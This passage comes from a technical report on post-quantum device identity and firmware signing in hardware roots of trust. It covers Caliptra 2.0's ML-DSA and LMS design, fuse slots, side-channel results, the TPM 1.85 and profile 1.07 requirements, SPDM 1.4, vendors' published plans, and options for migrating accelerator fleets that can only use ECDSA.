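The vault holds the 48-byte ECDSA private key itself, but only a 32-byte seed for ML-DSA. The circuits expand this seed into the full 4,896-byte private key each time the ROM needs a signature.

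The ROM then derives secrets for two more layers. It mixes the owner's fuses into the CDI to get an owner-level secret, then mixes that secret with a measurement of the first firmware and its settings to get a secret for the firmware. It derives a P-384 key and an ML-DSA-87 key from each secret, again under separate labels. The ROM certifies each layer in the usual DICE way and verifies each signature after making it, which would catch any corrupted by a hardware fault.

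### Two signing requests and two certificates

In the factory, the ROM prepares a certificate signing request for each of the two device keys, one ECDSA and one ML-DSA. Both requests leave the chip in one package, which has room for 512 bytes for the ECDSA request and 7,680 bytes for the ML-DSA request. The ML-DSA public key (2,592 bytes) and signature (4,627 bytes) alone take 7,219 bytes.

The package ends with a 64-byte authentication code, which the ROM computes with HMAC and a secret shared with the maker. The maker's hardware security module checks this code before it signs anything, according to the CHIPS Alliance provisioning guide. Version 1.0 lacked this integrity protection. Shor's algorithm doesn't help an attacker forge the code, but the secret could leak. OCP warns that any key built into the circuits of every chip loses its value within a number of quarters, because someone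 in the supply chain can take one chip apart without being noticed. A maker that used such a key here would still have to guard the path from the chip to the CA.

The maker's CA returns two device certificates, one for each key. OCP's specification gives a different impression. It describes each certificate as having dual signatures, P-384 and ML-DSA-87, but its tables of certificate fields list only a P-384 key and an ECDSA signature. The ROM specification matches neither description. There the ROM builds two separate chains and has a separate command for fetching each owner-level certificate:

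- maker's CA → device key (ECDSA) → owner-level key (ECDSA) → firmware key (ECDSA)
- maker's CA → device key (ML-DSA) → owner-level key (ML-DSA) → firmware key (ML-DSA)

The certificate names in OCP's tables still read "Caliptra 1.0", so OCP probably carried the tables over from the earlier version. The ROM specification is the more reliable source for what a chip does, and the provisioning guide is consistent with it.

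With separate chains, a customer can stop relying on ECDSA without waiting for a new certificate format, because the verifier can ignore the ECDSA chain. If the customer wants the protection of both algorithms, the verifier has to check both chains and confirm that they belong to the same chip. The verifier can't use serial numbers for this because Caliptra computes them from the public keys, which differ. But the certificates that the ROM issues also contain a device identifier from the fuses, and this should match in both chains.

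Caliptra never reads the CA's certificates, so the maker can choose the CA's algorithm and could, for example, put an SLH-DSA root above the ML-DSA device certificates. If the maker used an ECDSA root, the chain would be no stronger against a quantum attack than the old one.

The ROM produces signing requests only while the chip is in its manufacturing state. It therefore makes sense for a maker to get both certificates in the factory, even if no customer has asked for ML-DSA yet.

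### Where the 4,627-byte signature goes

OCP advises storing the device certificate's signature in fuses and rebuilding the rest of the certificate from a template. This suits ECDSA, whose 96-byte signature takes 768 fuse bits. An ML-DSA-87 signature would take 37,016 bits, about six times as many as Caliptra's 16 slots for hashes of maker keys would take together.

CHIPS Alliance instead advises makers to store the signatures in the wider chip's non-volatile storage, such as flash memory, or in another "accessible service". The fuses hold only the data the ROM needs to issue the next certificate. Adding ML-DSA increased this data from 352 bits to 512, because the ROM needs a second 20-byte key identifier.

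Someone who can write to the flash memory could erase the signature and stop the chip from attesting until its owner restores a copy. They could not make a false certificate, because the signature is not secret and matches only the certificate that the CA signed. Keeping the signature outside the fuses also makes it easier for the maker to issue a replacement. But if the only copy is on the maker's server, a second owner can attest the chip only while somebody maintains that server.

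### How the ROM checks firmware

A firmware image for Caliptra contains public keys, signatures, a signed header, a table of contents and two pieces of code. The CHIPS Alliance ROM specification and OCP describe essentially the same checks:

1. The ROM hashes the maker's two lists of permitted keys and compares the result with the 384-bit value in the fuses. One list has up to four ECDSA keys. The other has up to four ML-DSA keys or up to 32 LMS keys.
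2. It confirms that the two maker keys in the image are on these lists and that nobody has burned their revocation bits.
3. It hashes the owner's two public keys and compares the result with a value that the owner can burn into other fuses.
4. It verifies the maker's ECDSA signature on the header, and then the maker's ML-DSA or LMS signature.
5. It verifies the owner's two signatures in the same way.
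6. It checks the table of contents against a hash in the header, and each piece of code against a hash in the table. It also rejects code whose security version number is lower than the one in the fuses.

All four signatures have to verify. The image format has a type for ECDSA with ML-DSA and another for ECDSA with LMS, but none for ECDSA alone, so an attacker can't avoid the post-quantum check by leaving out the ML-DSA or LMS signature.

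The owner's signatures protect a chip only if the hash of the owner's keys has been burned into the chip's fuses. Until then, the ROM accepts any owner key, though it includes the key in its measurements so that a verifier can detect an unexpected one. Someone who has stolen the maker's keys could therefore load malicious firmware onto the chip by also signing it with owner keys they generated themselves.

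The maker also chooses the post-quantum scheme for the owner, because one type field applies to the whole image. If the maker selects LMS, every cloud company that signs its own images must track one-time keys too. Caliptra supports only one LMS tree at a time for the owner and 32 for the maker. LMS signatures are quicker to check than ML-DSA signatures, but using them doesn't make the image smaller, because the format reserves 4,628 bytes for a post-quantum signature under either scheme.

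The ROM derives the firmware's keys from a measurement that covers the choice of scheme and the position of the active keys on the lists. A verifier with the expected values can therefore detect a chip with the wrong setting. Because the measurement is a hash, the verifier can't read the setting from the certificate and has to calculate the expected result in advance.

Caliptra also uses ML-DSA to control debugging, even on a chip that uses LMS for firmware. Unlocking debugging on a production chip in subsystem mode requires both an ECDSA and an ML-DSA signature on a random challenge from the chip. An attacker who could forge both signatures could open the debugging interface, but Caliptra limits the damage by clearing its secrets first. The debugging state also changes the keys and certificates that the chip produces.

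### Which fuses can change in the field

OCP's 2.0 specification, CHIPS Alliance's hardware specification for the subsystem, and the provisioning guide differ on which of these settings a maker or owner can still burn after the chip leaves the factory.

| Setting | 2.0 specification | Subsystem hardware specification | Provisioning guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Hash of the maker's key lists | One slot, at manufacture | First slot at manufacture; up to 15 more then or in the field | 16 slots, all at manufacture |
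| Choice of ML-DSA or LMS | In the field | In the field, separately for each slot | At manufacture, separately for each slot |
| Revocation bits | In the field | In the field | In the field |

The map in the 2.0 specification is marked as needing an update for 2.0, so it is the least reliable of the three. The other two may be compatible, since the hardware specification seems to describe what the circuits allow, while the provisioning guide, which sets no requirements, describes what CHIPS Alliance recommends. All three agree only that revocation bits stay available and that the first hash is permanent.

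Even if a maker can still burn the fuse that selects the scheme, burning only that fuse would disable the chip, because the fused hash covers the list of ML-DSA keys. After a switch to LMS, the ROM would reject every ML-DSA image for being the wrong type, and every LMS image because the new key list would not match the hash.

The fuse encoding also makes the choice hard to change. In CHIPS Alliance's *ROM Fuses*, one burned bit selects ML-DSA and two select LMS. A burned bit can't be cleared, so a chip could at best move from ML-DSA to LMS and never back. The same document recommends error correction for this field, which suits a value the maker writes only once, because burning another bit later would leave the stored check bits wrong.

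A maker that wants to be able to change schemes therefore needs a second hash slot. It could burn the hash of an ECDSA and ML-DSA list into the first slot and the hash of an ECDSA and LMS list into the second, with the matching scheme for each. A slot takes about 425 fuse bits, including its revocation bits but not the extra copies that protect against faults. The hardware specification defaults to one slot, so a maker has to decide whether to add a second while designing the chip.

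Filling a blank slot later is more difficult. Once the ROM has found the hash it will use, it locks that slot and all higher ones until the next cold boot, so running firmware cannot add a hash. The boot code has to add it during a restart, in response to a valid request. If the maker permanently locked that group of fuses at the factory, no hash can be added.

CHIPS Alliance's *In-Field Fuse Programming (IFP) Specification* lets each chip designer decide how to authorize fuse burning in the field. Its examples include requests that are signed or authenticated with an HMAC. If the signature is ECDSA, an attacker with a quantum computer could forge a request and burn a hash of their own keys into a blank slot. HMAC doesn't have this weakness, but the chip and its maker must share a secret and protect it for the life of the chip.

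### When one firmware-signing key leaks

Someone who steals one of the maker's ML-DSA signing keys can't use it alone, because the ROM also requires the maker's ECDSA signature. To retire the stolen key, the maker signs a new image with the next ML-DSA key on the list. Each owner installs the image, restarts the chip and then burns the revocation bit for the stolen key. If an owner burns the bit first, the chip will reject its existing firmware at the next cold boot.

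Changing the maker key requires a cold boot. Caliptra can update its firmware without interrupting the chip's work, but the ROM rejects such an update if its maker key differs from the one used at the last cold boot. An operator with thousands of accelerators in a long training run would have to schedule the change.

A chip with four ML-DSA keys on its list can change keys three times. LMS should allow 31 changes, since the fuse map has 32 revocation bits for it. However, revocation fuses need redundant copies to guard against faults, and CHIPS Alliance notes that if software provides the redundancy, at most 16 bits remain. The maker could then revoke at most half the LMS keys, so it should keep the others in reserve only if the chip's hardware provides the redundancy.

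### When an algorithm fails

The table shows the effect on chips that use each scheme for firmware. The identity column applies to both kinds of chip because Caliptra does not use LMS for identity.

| What fails | Firmware check with ML-DSA | Firmware check with LMS | Device identity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A quantum computer breaks ECDSA | Safe | Safe | ML-DSA chain still works |
| A conventional attack breaks ML-DSA | Safe until ECDSA fails too | Safe | ECDSA chain works until a quantum computer breaks it |
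| A quantum attack breaks ML-DSA | Attacker can forge | Safe | Neither chain works |

If ECDSA is broken, the maker doesn't have to change anything on the chip, because the second signature still keeps out malicious firmware. Customers, however, have to set their verifiers to reject the ECDSA chain.

If a conventional attack breaks ML-DSA, the maker has time to replace it until a quantum computer arrives. If a second slot is ready, the maker can sign a new image with ECDSA and LMS and have owners restart their chips from that slot. Owners then revoke all four ML-DSA keys in the first slot, using fuses that remain available under all three documents. Until they do, a chip that accepts either slot is only as safe as the weaker one.

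This procedure depends on code outside Caliptra. According to CHIPS Alliance, the MCU's boot code picks a slot and passes its hash, scheme and revocation bits to Caliptra, which receives data for only one slot at a time. That code is in ROM too, so the maker has to test switching slots before making the chips.

A maker with only one slot has no such option. Its chips would depend on ECDSA alone, with no post-quantum protection. This strengthens the case for choosing LMS for firmware from the start, if the maker and its customers can reliably record which keys have been used.

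The chip's identity is harder to repair. The ROM can check LMS signatures but cannot create them, so it has no third algorithm for proving that identity. New firmware could add one, but it would need a secret from which to derive the key.

Version 2.1 has a "key ladder" that might supply this secret. According to the CHIPS Alliance ROM specification, the ladder gives firmware a secret tied to its security version number. The ROM starts from the owner-level secret and applies a one-way function repeatedly, with fewer rounds for newer versions. If the highest possible version is 128, version 5 gets the result after 123 rounds and version 6 the result after 122. Version 6 can compute version 5's secret by applying the function once more, but version 5 cannot reverse the function to get version 6's.

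The secret stays the same through ordinary updates, unlike the CDI that Caliptra passes from layer to layer. If a flaw in version 5 exposes its secret, the maker can fix the flaw and raise the version number to 6, which gives the firmware a new secret that an attacker doesn't have. This avoids much of the risk of giving firmware a single permanent secret. In principle, new firmware could use its secret to derive a key for a replacement algorithm. But CHIPS Alliance has not designed the ladder for that purpose, and a CA would still need convincing evidence that the new key belonged to a genuine chip.

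### Why the device identity is not renewable

Caliptra's device keys depend only on the seed and on labels in the ROM, so a firmware update doesn't change them, unlike the keys for the firmware layers. OCP describes the device identity as not renewable for this reason and aims to reduce the need for it in daily operation. ML-DSA doesn't change this, because both device keys come from the same seed.

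Owners can add their own randomness, which OCP calls field entropy. The chip has 256 fuse bits for it. OCP describes these as four 8-byte slots in one place and two 16-byte slots in another, and the fuse map in the provisioning guide has four. When an owner requests it, the chip should mix a value from the owner with output from its own random-number generator and burn the result into the first free slot. After the next reset, the chip has new owner-level keys for both ECDSA and ML-DSA.

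The more slots the owner fills, the better this protects against someone who copied the seed before delivery. A single 8-byte slot adds 64 bits, which an attacker with the seed and a suitable quantum computer could search in about 2³² steps using Grover's algorithm. Filling two slots raises this to about 2⁶⁴ steps. Filling all four raises it to about 2¹²⁸ but leaves none for the next owner.

OCP does not expect second-hand buyers to have free slots. The chip still works with the values already in its fuses, so it can be resold, but the new owner has to rely on randomness that earlier owners added.

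The device key signs the certificate for the new owner-level key, but OCP assumes that a thief may already have the device key and could sign a false certificate. The owner therefore has to register the chip for the first time in a setting where a remote attacker can't substitute a different key. Afterwards, the owner should keep a list of the owner-level certificates it trusts, because Caliptra has no revocation service for them. These steps don't help if an attacker reads the fuses after the owner has programmed them, for instance while the chip is away for repair.

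Some chips protect the record of who owns them with a key derived from the owner-level secret, and programming new field entropy into the fuses changes that key. CHIPS Alliance warns that the boot code must then protect the record again with the new key, because otherwise the chip could become unusable or need a special recovery procedure.

Field entropy is of little benefit to someone who rents a GPU, because the operator chooses when to program it and maintains the list of trusted keys.

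### Adams Bridge: speed and leakage

Caliptra runs its ML-DSA operations on an open hardware accelerator called Adams Bridge. When a chip that uses ML-DSA to verify firmware cold boots, the ROM generates three ML-DSA key pairs, makes two signatures and verifies four, not counting its self-tests. Caliptra boots in under 200 milliseconds at 400 MHz, but OCP doesn't say how much of that time ML-DSA takes.

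Software would take up much of this time. Going by wolfSSL's boot test, four checks at 400 MHz would take roughly 40 milliseconds, and the processor would still have to generate keys and sign.

The accelerator's resistance to power analysis is a more serious concern than its speed. In 2025, Karabulut and Azarderakhsh reported recovering ML-DSA keys from an early version of Adams Bridge using about 10,000 traces, or recordings of its power use. In a 2026 paper, the accelerator's designers report no first-order leakage in its critical datapaths in tests with up to a million traces.

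The newer result is a substantial improvement, but it covers only first-order leakage in the datapaths that the designers consider critical. First-order leakage means that the average power use at a single moment depends on a secret. A design can pass a test for it and still be open to attacks that combine measurements from several moments. The cryptographer Markku-Juhani Saarinen is critical of the design. A finished accelerator may also behave differently from the open circuits, because OCP leaves physical countermeasures to each maker.

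Caliptra's design gives the device key some protection, because the key signs one certificate at each cold boot and the ROM then erases the key. Collecting 10,000 of its signatures would therefore take 10,000 cold boots. That would deter a visitor to a data centre, but not someone who owns the machine and has months to work on it.

OCP reasons that Caliptra occupies less than one square millimetre of a large chip, so the chip's other activity would hide Caliptra's power use from all but extremely resourceful attackers. OCP also excludes attacks that open the chip's package, and the draft 2.1 specification from CHIPS Alliance excludes electromagnetic measurements that require removing the lid. These limits are reasonable for a cloud company protecting its own machines, but less so where the owner is the suspected attacker, as in GPU rental and export control.

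### Which chips contain version 2

OCP lists Google and Microsoft as committed to using Caliptra in their own cloud chips, and AMD in its server chips. Nvidia contributed to the specification but is not listed. OCP names no products, shipping dates or Caliptra versions, so a company could meet its commitment with a 1.x design, which has no ML-DSA. Anyone buying accelerators for post-quantum attestation should ask the maker which Caliptra version and mode the chip uses and whether the CA has issued its ML-DSA certificate. If the chip may run into the 2040s, they should also ask how many hash slots it has, since the maker may be unable to add more later.

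## Post-quantum support in TPMs, accelerators, processors and FPGAs

Caliptra is a design that chipmakers can adopt, so its specification does not tell a buyer what is on sale. Several makers already advertise post-quantum security in their chips, but the phrase can refer to any of three abilities:

- The chip runs firmware only if it has a valid post-quantum signature.
- The chip signs its attestations with a post-quantum key of its own.
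- The chip has a device certificate in which the maker's CA vouches for a post-quantum key.

A chip maker can add a post-quantum firmware check on its own, but post-quantum signatures and certificates also depend on the CA and on customers' verifiers. A GPU renter needs both the signature and the certificate, because anyone can generate an ML-DSA key on a laptop and claim it belongs to a GPU.

The table is current as of early December 2026. "No known statement" means the maker does not appear to have published anything on the point.

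| Device | Checks firmware | Signs attestations | Device certificate |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Intel Core Ultra and Xeon 6 with P-cores | Shipped, for microcode | No known statement beyond a general 2030 goal | Same |
| OpenTitan, in Chromebooks | Shipped, with SLH-DSA | ML-DSA planned for the next generation | No known statement |
| Altera Agilex 3 and 5, selected models | Shipped, with ML-DSA | No known statement | No known statement |
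| TPMs that follow profile 1.07 | Specified for parts sold as upgradable | Specified, with ML-DSA | Specified, for an ML-KEM key |
| Chips with Caliptra 2.0 | In the open design; no product named | Same | Same |
| NVIDIA Blackwell and Vera Rubin | No known statement | No known statement | No known statement |
| AMD EPYC | Caliptra planned, version unknown | Same | Same |
| Google's own cloud chips | Caliptra in use, version unknown | Same | Same |

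### Firmware checks already on sale

Intel was early to add post-quantum firmware checks. In its annual security report, Intel (2026) says it added quantum-resistant checks on microcode, the updatable low-level code inside a processor, to Core Ultra client chips in 2023 and to Xeon 6 server chips with P-cores in 2024. That year it also added post-quantum protection to the security engine's firmware in one series of laptop chips.

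Intel does not name the signature scheme for microcode. It describes its algorithms for processor firmware as compliant with CNSA 2.0, which would mean LMS, XMSS or ML-DSA-87, but labels this work "nearing completion". Intel also advertises post-quantum memory encryption, which appears to mean longer symmetric keys. These do not prevent signature forgery.

OpenTitan, the root of trust with a ROM in its metal layers, uses SLH-DSA. Google's *OpenTitan shipping in production* (2026) describes it as the first open-source root of trust on the market with post-quantum secure boot. Nuvoton makes the chip, which is now in Chromebooks. It should reach Google's data centres soon, according to Fraunhofer AISEC's *Laboratory Security Evaluation of the OpenTitan Silicon Root of Trust*.

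*Post-Quantum Secure Boot on OpenTitan*, from August 2024, describes a ROM that contains a complete implementation of SPHINCS+, the scheme that became SLH-DSA. The first sample chips had come back from the factory earlier that year, but NIST released the final standard only the day before the developers published their account. A late change by NIST could have left those samples unable to check standard signatures.

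Google plans a second generation of OpenTitan with ML-DSA and ML-KEM, according to daily.dev's summary of its announcement. This suggests that the current chip cannot sign with ML-DSA and that SLH-DSA is too slow for attestation.

An FPGA's owner can load new circuits after delivery, including circuits for ML-DSA. But the chip has to check the owner's design before those circuits exist, so a part of the chip that the design does not configure has to do the check. Altera (2025) announced post-quantum secure boot for one series of its Agilex 5 FPGAs in September 2025, and on 8 September 2026 it said that Agilex 3 and Agilex 5 devices with post-quantum support were available (Altera, 2026). *Altera Ships ML-DSA Secure Boot on Agilex 3 and 5 FPGAs* (Ivezic, 2026) identifies the scheme as ML-DSA. Altera's *Addressing PQC and CRA with Crypto-Agile Security in Agilex Devices* describes the feature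 as an option in selected devices, so buyers need to check the exact model.

### The TPM specifications of March 2026

TPMs have the most detailed public requirements for post-quantum identity. In March 2026, the Trusted Computing Group released version 1.85 of its TPM library, which defines what a TPM can do. The new version adds ML-DSA, including for attestation-signing keys, and ML-KEM, including for endorsement keys, according to the group's *New computing specification implements PQC measures to protect users from quantum attacks* (2026).

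A companion document, platform profile 1.07, lists which of these functions a TPM in a PC must have. It requires ML-KEM-768 or ML-KEM-1024, and ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87. It recommends supporting all three versions of each algorithm, including the smallest, ML-KEM-512 and ML-DSA-44.

The published profile's recommendation mistakenly listed the three versions of ML-DSA with an "or" between them, so readers could think ML-DSA-44 alone was enough. In July, Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) changed the "or" to "and" and confirmed that every TPM needs ML-DSA-65 or ML-DSA-87. A TPM with only ML-DSA-65 therefore meets the profile, but NSA accepts only ML-DSA-87 for national security systems.

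ML-DSA also changes how software requests a signature. With older schemes, the computer sends the TPM a hash to sign. ML-DSA signs the whole message, so version 1.85 adds commands for sending a long message in pieces. The computer can instead calculate ML-DSA's first hash, called mu, and send only that. But the August edition of Trusted Computing Group's *Errata for TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile for TPM 2.0* (2026) clarifies that TPMs need not support this shortcut. This has little effect on attestation, because the report is short and the TPM composes it itself.

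A December 2025 draft of Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile Specification for TPM 2.0* (2025) requires a TPM to be able to store a single item of 8,500 bytes, because a certificate for an ML-KEM-1024 key with an ML-DSA-87 signature takes up about 8,000 bytes. Some TPMs let software read only 512 bytes at a time, so fetching the certificate would take 16 reads. Private keys take up far less space because the TPM can store a 32-byte seed for an ML-DSA-87 key and a 64-byte seed for an ML-KEM-1024 key, compared with 144 bytes for a P-384 key.

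The draft does not require TPM makers to install endorsement certificates. Makers that install them must include at least one for an RSA-3072 or P-384 key and one for an ML-KEM key. Firmware-limited endorsement keys, which let a TPM get a new identity after a firmware flaw, are optional.

Buyers also need to know which algorithm the maker's CA used to sign the ML-KEM certificate, because one signed with ECDSA would be as easy to forge as the old certificates. The draft advises makers to consider the strength of their CA, but the Trusted Computing Group's *TCG PC Client Platform TPM Profile (PTP) Specification* leaves the contents of the certificates to a separate specification.

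### How a key that cannot sign proves identity

A TPM's endorsement key normally decrypts and does not sign. Its designers chose this partly for privacy. The key is long-lived, so if it signed every attestation, all verifiers could recognise the same machine. Instead, the TPM creates separate attestation keys and uses the endorsement key to convince a CA that they are genuine.

ML-KEM fits this arrangement. It is a key encapsulation mechanism, which lets anyone with a public key produce a random secret and a ciphertext from which only the holder of the private key can recover that secret. With ML-KEM-1024, the secret is 32 bytes long and the ciphertext 1,568 bytes. In outline, a TPM gets a certificate for a new attestation key as follows:

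1. The TPM creates an ML-DSA attestation key. Software sends its public half to a CA, along with the endorsement certificate.
2. The CA checks the endorsement certificate and uses the ML-KEM key in it to produce a secret and a ciphertext.
3. The CA encrypts a random challenge with a key derived from the secret. It also ties the challenge to a hash of the attestation key's public data.
4. The TPM recovers the secret from the ciphertext. It releases the challenge only if it holds the attestation key that matches the hash.
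5. The CA receives the correct challenge and issues a certificate for the attestation key.

An impostor without the private endorsement key cannot complete the fourth step. A genuine TPM will not complete it for a key that an attacker made in software.

Attestation depends on secure decryption as well as secure signatures. AMD's *Trusted Platform Module (TPM) Reference Code Errata* describes a security flaw from 2026, a timing leak in the reference code for RSA decryption. An attacker with high privileges on the machine could use the leak to read data encrypted to the endorsement key or to falsify attestation keys, although the flaw was not in any signature code.

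A quantum computer would have the same effect on every TPM with an RSA or elliptic-curve endorsement key. An attacker could compute the private key from the endorsement key's certificate, decrypt the CA's challenge, and get a certificate for an ML-DSA key stored on an ordinary computer. Adding ML-DSA attestation keys to a TPM therefore gives little protection if CAs still accept its old endorsement key.

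Computers encrypt other secrets to the endorsement key, such as values that protect their sessions with the TPM, so an old endorsement key is also exposed to "harvest now, decrypt later" attacks.

### "PQC-ready" and "PQC-upgradable"

In August 2026, the Trusted Computing Group defined two labels for TPM support of post-quantum cryptography (PQC). According to the group's *Is your TPM truly PQC ready?* (2026), a "PQC-ready" TPM already meets profile 1.07, while a "PQC-upgradable" one can meet it only after a secure update in the field. The group's *New guidance sets benchmark for true quantum-safe security readiness* (2026) warns of TPMs advertised as compliant that lack the full set of functions.

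The update process must itself resist quantum attack, which rules out TPMs that check new firmware with only RSA or ECDSA. A machine might stay in storage until an attacker can forge the signature on an update.

The December draft also lets makers provide the post-quantum endorsement certificates through a field upgrade. In that case, an endorsement certificate lists the firmware version that makes them available, so a verifier can tell whether a TPM that presents only an old certificate could present a post-quantum one.

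In *Quantum-Ready Hardware May Not Be What It Seems* (Underhill, 2026), Denis Calderone of Suzu Labs says that "Ready is a testable fact", whereas "upgradable" is a promise about a vendor's plans. The distinction is useful, but for now buyers must rely on the maker's evidence for both labels. When the Trusted Computing Group published the labels, it had not opened certification under profile 1.07 and named no qualifying TPM models. The European certificate for ENISA's *Protection Profile PC Client Specific TPM*, a set of security requirements for evaluating TPMs, covers library versions 1.59 and 1.83, which do not include the post-quantum algorithms.

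Developers can already try the new functions in software. wolfSSL's *Full Release Overview* describes a software TPM with the eight new commands in version 1.85.

A PQC-ready TPM does not make the rest of the machine ready. Secure Boot, for example, has its own signatures, and the UEFI Forum's *UEFI PQC Webinar* (April 2026) was still presenting plans to move those signatures, and the lists of trusted and blocked software, to post-quantum algorithms.

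### SPDM and larger certificate chains

A server can ask a GPU or network card for its certificates and measurements through the Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM), a standard from the industry association DMTF. The two sides can then agree on keys for an encrypted session.

Version 1.4 of DMTF's *Security Protocol and Data Model (SPDM) Specification* (2025), published in May 2025, added post-quantum support. Hilland and Henning (2024) had presented the working group's progress eight months earlier in *SPDM & Post Quantum Crypto*. Version 1.4 supports ML-DSA and SLH-DSA for signatures and ML-KEM for key exchange, and according to PQShield's *Post-quantum security in platform management*, it allows all security levels of each.

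Larger keys and signatures mean more data to send. A five-certificate ML-DSA-87 chain is 36 kilobytes, which adds negligible delay over PCI Express, the fast link between a processor and its GPUs. But a server's management controller may use a two-wire bus at 400 kHz, which carries at most about 44,000 bytes per second. At that rate the chain would take 0.8 seconds, compared with 0.02 for P-384, and a controller that checked eight GPUs in turn over one bus would need about 6.5 seconds. The host can avoid most repeat transfers by first requesting a hash of the chain and comparing it with a stored copy, until a firmware update changes the upper certificates.

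A signed measurement report with 64 records of about 55 bytes each would also grow, from roughly 3.6 kilobytes with P-384 to 8.1 kilobytes with ML-DSA-87. Some devices can't send that much in one message. DMTF's *SPDM 1.4 Features Overview* (2025) lists a solution introduced in version 1.2, which lets devices split large messages into chunks. A device without chunking could still send its certificates, because SPDM lets the host request a chain in portions, but it might not be able to send an ML-DSA signature.

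SPDM 1.4 still supports the older algorithms, and the device picks a signature scheme from a list the host offers. To prevent a downgrade attack, a host that expects ML-DSA from a particular GPU model has to leave ECDSA off the list.

### What accelerator and processor makers have published

NVIDIA does not appear to have published a plan for post-quantum device certificates on Blackwell or its successor, Vera Rubin. According to VentureBeat, the Vera Rubin NVL72 rack, announced in January 2026, encrypts every bus across 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs. This protects data moving between chips, but a GPU can still use ECDSA to prove its identity.

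NVIDIA does market itself as a supplier of computing power for post-quantum cryptography. Its cuPQC library helps developers run lattice-based and hash-based cryptography quickly on its GPUs. The library runs on the GPU's ordinary computing cores, which cannot access the device seed, so it cannot give the GPU a new identity.

Replacing NVIDIA's identities would involve other components as well as the GPUs. In GB200 switch systems, NVIDIA keeps attestation keys in an external root of trust, an internal one or a TPM, depending on the component, and provides a certificate chain for each. Attestation of the whole system would not be fully post-quantum until all these components had new keys and certificates.

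AMD does not appear to have said which post-quantum signatures its EPYC server processors support or will support. Its commitment to use Caliptra in server chips is the best public indication, but Caliptra 1.x does not support ML-DSA.

Intel has published more, but not about device identity. Intel's *Securing the Future* mentions work on post-quantum SPDM and repeats the company's goal of using quantum-resistant algorithms throughout all new platforms by 2030. It does not mention a post-quantum attestation key or device certificate. In StorageNewsletter, Intel's Ronak Singhal called post-quantum resilience a goal for "the coming years".

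This gap affects AI servers that combine chips from different makers. Intel's TDX Connect gives a protected virtual machine on a Xeon 6 an encrypted link to a GPU, and Intel lists NVIDIA's Blackwell as a supported platform. The Xeon can check its own microcode with a post-quantum signature, but that check does not help verify that the GPU is genuine.

Google uses both open designs, Caliptra for roots of trust inside larger chips and OpenTitan for its separate Titan security chips, according to Google Cloud's *Titanium hardware security architecture at Google*. Google does not appear to have published which Caliptra version its AI accelerators (TPUs) contain, or whether they have ML-DSA certificates.

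Several of these companies helped write the TPM requirements. Infosecurity Magazine's *New Guidance Helps Businesses Verify Quantum-Safe Hardware Claims* names Intel, Google, Microsoft and NVIDIA among almost 90 contributors to profile 1.07. Their engineers evidently understand what a post-quantum identity requires, but contributing to a standard does not commit them to a product or a release date.

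Google's *Quantum frontiers may be closer than they appear*, from March 2026, gives 2029 as the target for the company's post-quantum migration, and Gonzales (2026), in *Google Cloud’s 2029 Quantum-Security Roadmap*, reports the same target for its cloud. An accelerator that Google installed in 2025 could easily still be running in 2029. If its ROM supports only ECDSA, Google will have to retire it, make an exception for it, or find another way to verify that it is genuine.

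## Moving chips already in service to post-quantum identities

Suppose a cloud company owns 10,000 accelerators that can sign only with ECDSA and whose ROM accepts firmware signed only with ECDSA. The table compares six ways to prepare such a fleet for quantum computers that could forge these signatures. No maker appears to have published a migration plan for AI accelerators, so the comparison and the procedures below are inferred from general standards and experience with phones, TPMs and processors.

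| Option | What it protects against | What still depends on ECDSA | Who must act | Main cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Post-quantum CA signatures | Certificates for invented chips | Every signature the chip makes; the firmware check | Maker; customers update verifiers | A new CA |
| Signed, dated list of genuine keys | Certificates for invented chips | Every signature the chip makes; the firmware check | Maker; customers update verifiers | Preserving the list for decades |
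| ML-DSA key made by firmware | Invented chips and forged reports | The one-time proof that the new key is genuine; the firmware check | Maker, owner and customers | New firmware, restarts and a deadline |
| Post-quantum module on the board | Impersonation of the board | The link between module and accelerator; the firmware check | Server maker and owner | Hardware and labour |
| Shared secret | Invented chips and forged reports | The firmware check; also enrolment, if the maker kept no secret | Maker, owner and customers | A permanent online service and a dangerous database |
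| Retirement from attested work | Customers trusting a forged report | The firmware check, for as long as the chips stay in use | Owner; customers reject ECDSA | Lost use or resale value |

### New certificates for the existing keys

The maker can set up a CA that signs with ML-DSA or SLH-DSA and have it certify each chip's existing public key. This produces a mixed chain:

- new root (SLH-DSA) → issuing CA (ML-DSA) → device key (ECDSA) → firmware key (ECDSA) → report

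Once verifiers stop trusting the old root, an attacker with a quantum computer can no longer certify chips that don't exist and has to break a real chip's key. At an hour per key, breaking every key in the fleet would take about 14 months, whereas under the old chain, an hour spent breaking the issuing CA's key would let the attacker certify any number of fake chips. One broken chip key is still enough to deceive someone renting a single GPU, and customers would notice the same key in several places only if their verifiers shared records.

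The owner doesn't have to change anything on the chips, because verifiers can download the new certificates from the maker. Some chips could also store the certificates and send them to verifiers. DMTF added certificate installation to SPDM in version 1.2.

Some verifiers will support ML-DSA but trust only the old root. Reddy et al. (2025), in *Guidance for Migration to Composite, Dual, or PQC Authentication*, explain that these verifiers can check a post-quantum chain only if the old root has signed a certificate in it. That signature keeps old software working, but an attacker who breaks the old root's key can create their own post-quantum CA. Reddy et al. stress that new certificates give no quantum protection until verifiers reject the classical ones. They expect dropping classical certificates to be easiest where one organisation manages both sides, as when a cloud company checks its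 own fleet. A GPU renter depends on the maker for the certificates and probably the verification software.

The maker could sign one list of genuine keys instead of issuing a certificate for each chip. It would hash each public key and combine the hashes in a tree, as LMS does with one-time keys. One SLH-DSA signature on the root would then cover every chip. For a million chips, the tree has 20 levels, so proving that a key is on the list takes 20 × 48 = 960 bytes with SHA-384. The maker should also publish the root hash in a public log or with a time-stamping service that doesn't depend on ECDSA, so that anyone could confirm years later that the list existed before forgery became possible.

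Google already uses a list of keys for Android phones. Android Developers Blog (2022) announced that manufacturers would stop putting attestation private keys into phones at the factory and instead read out each phone's public key. The phone later receives short-lived certificates over the air. Google made this method optional in Android 12 and mandatory in Android 13. Android's *Remote Provisioning HAL* also lets manufacturers themselves certify the keys, but they must first pass an audit of their factory, CA and incident response.

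That system shows that a maker can record keys at very large scale, but it is not yet post-quantum. Android lists only elliptic-curve algorithms for factory certificates. According to Google's *Security for the Quantum Era*, Android 17 begins moving attestation certificates to post-quantum algorithms, while the corresponding work on remote provisioning is still planned.

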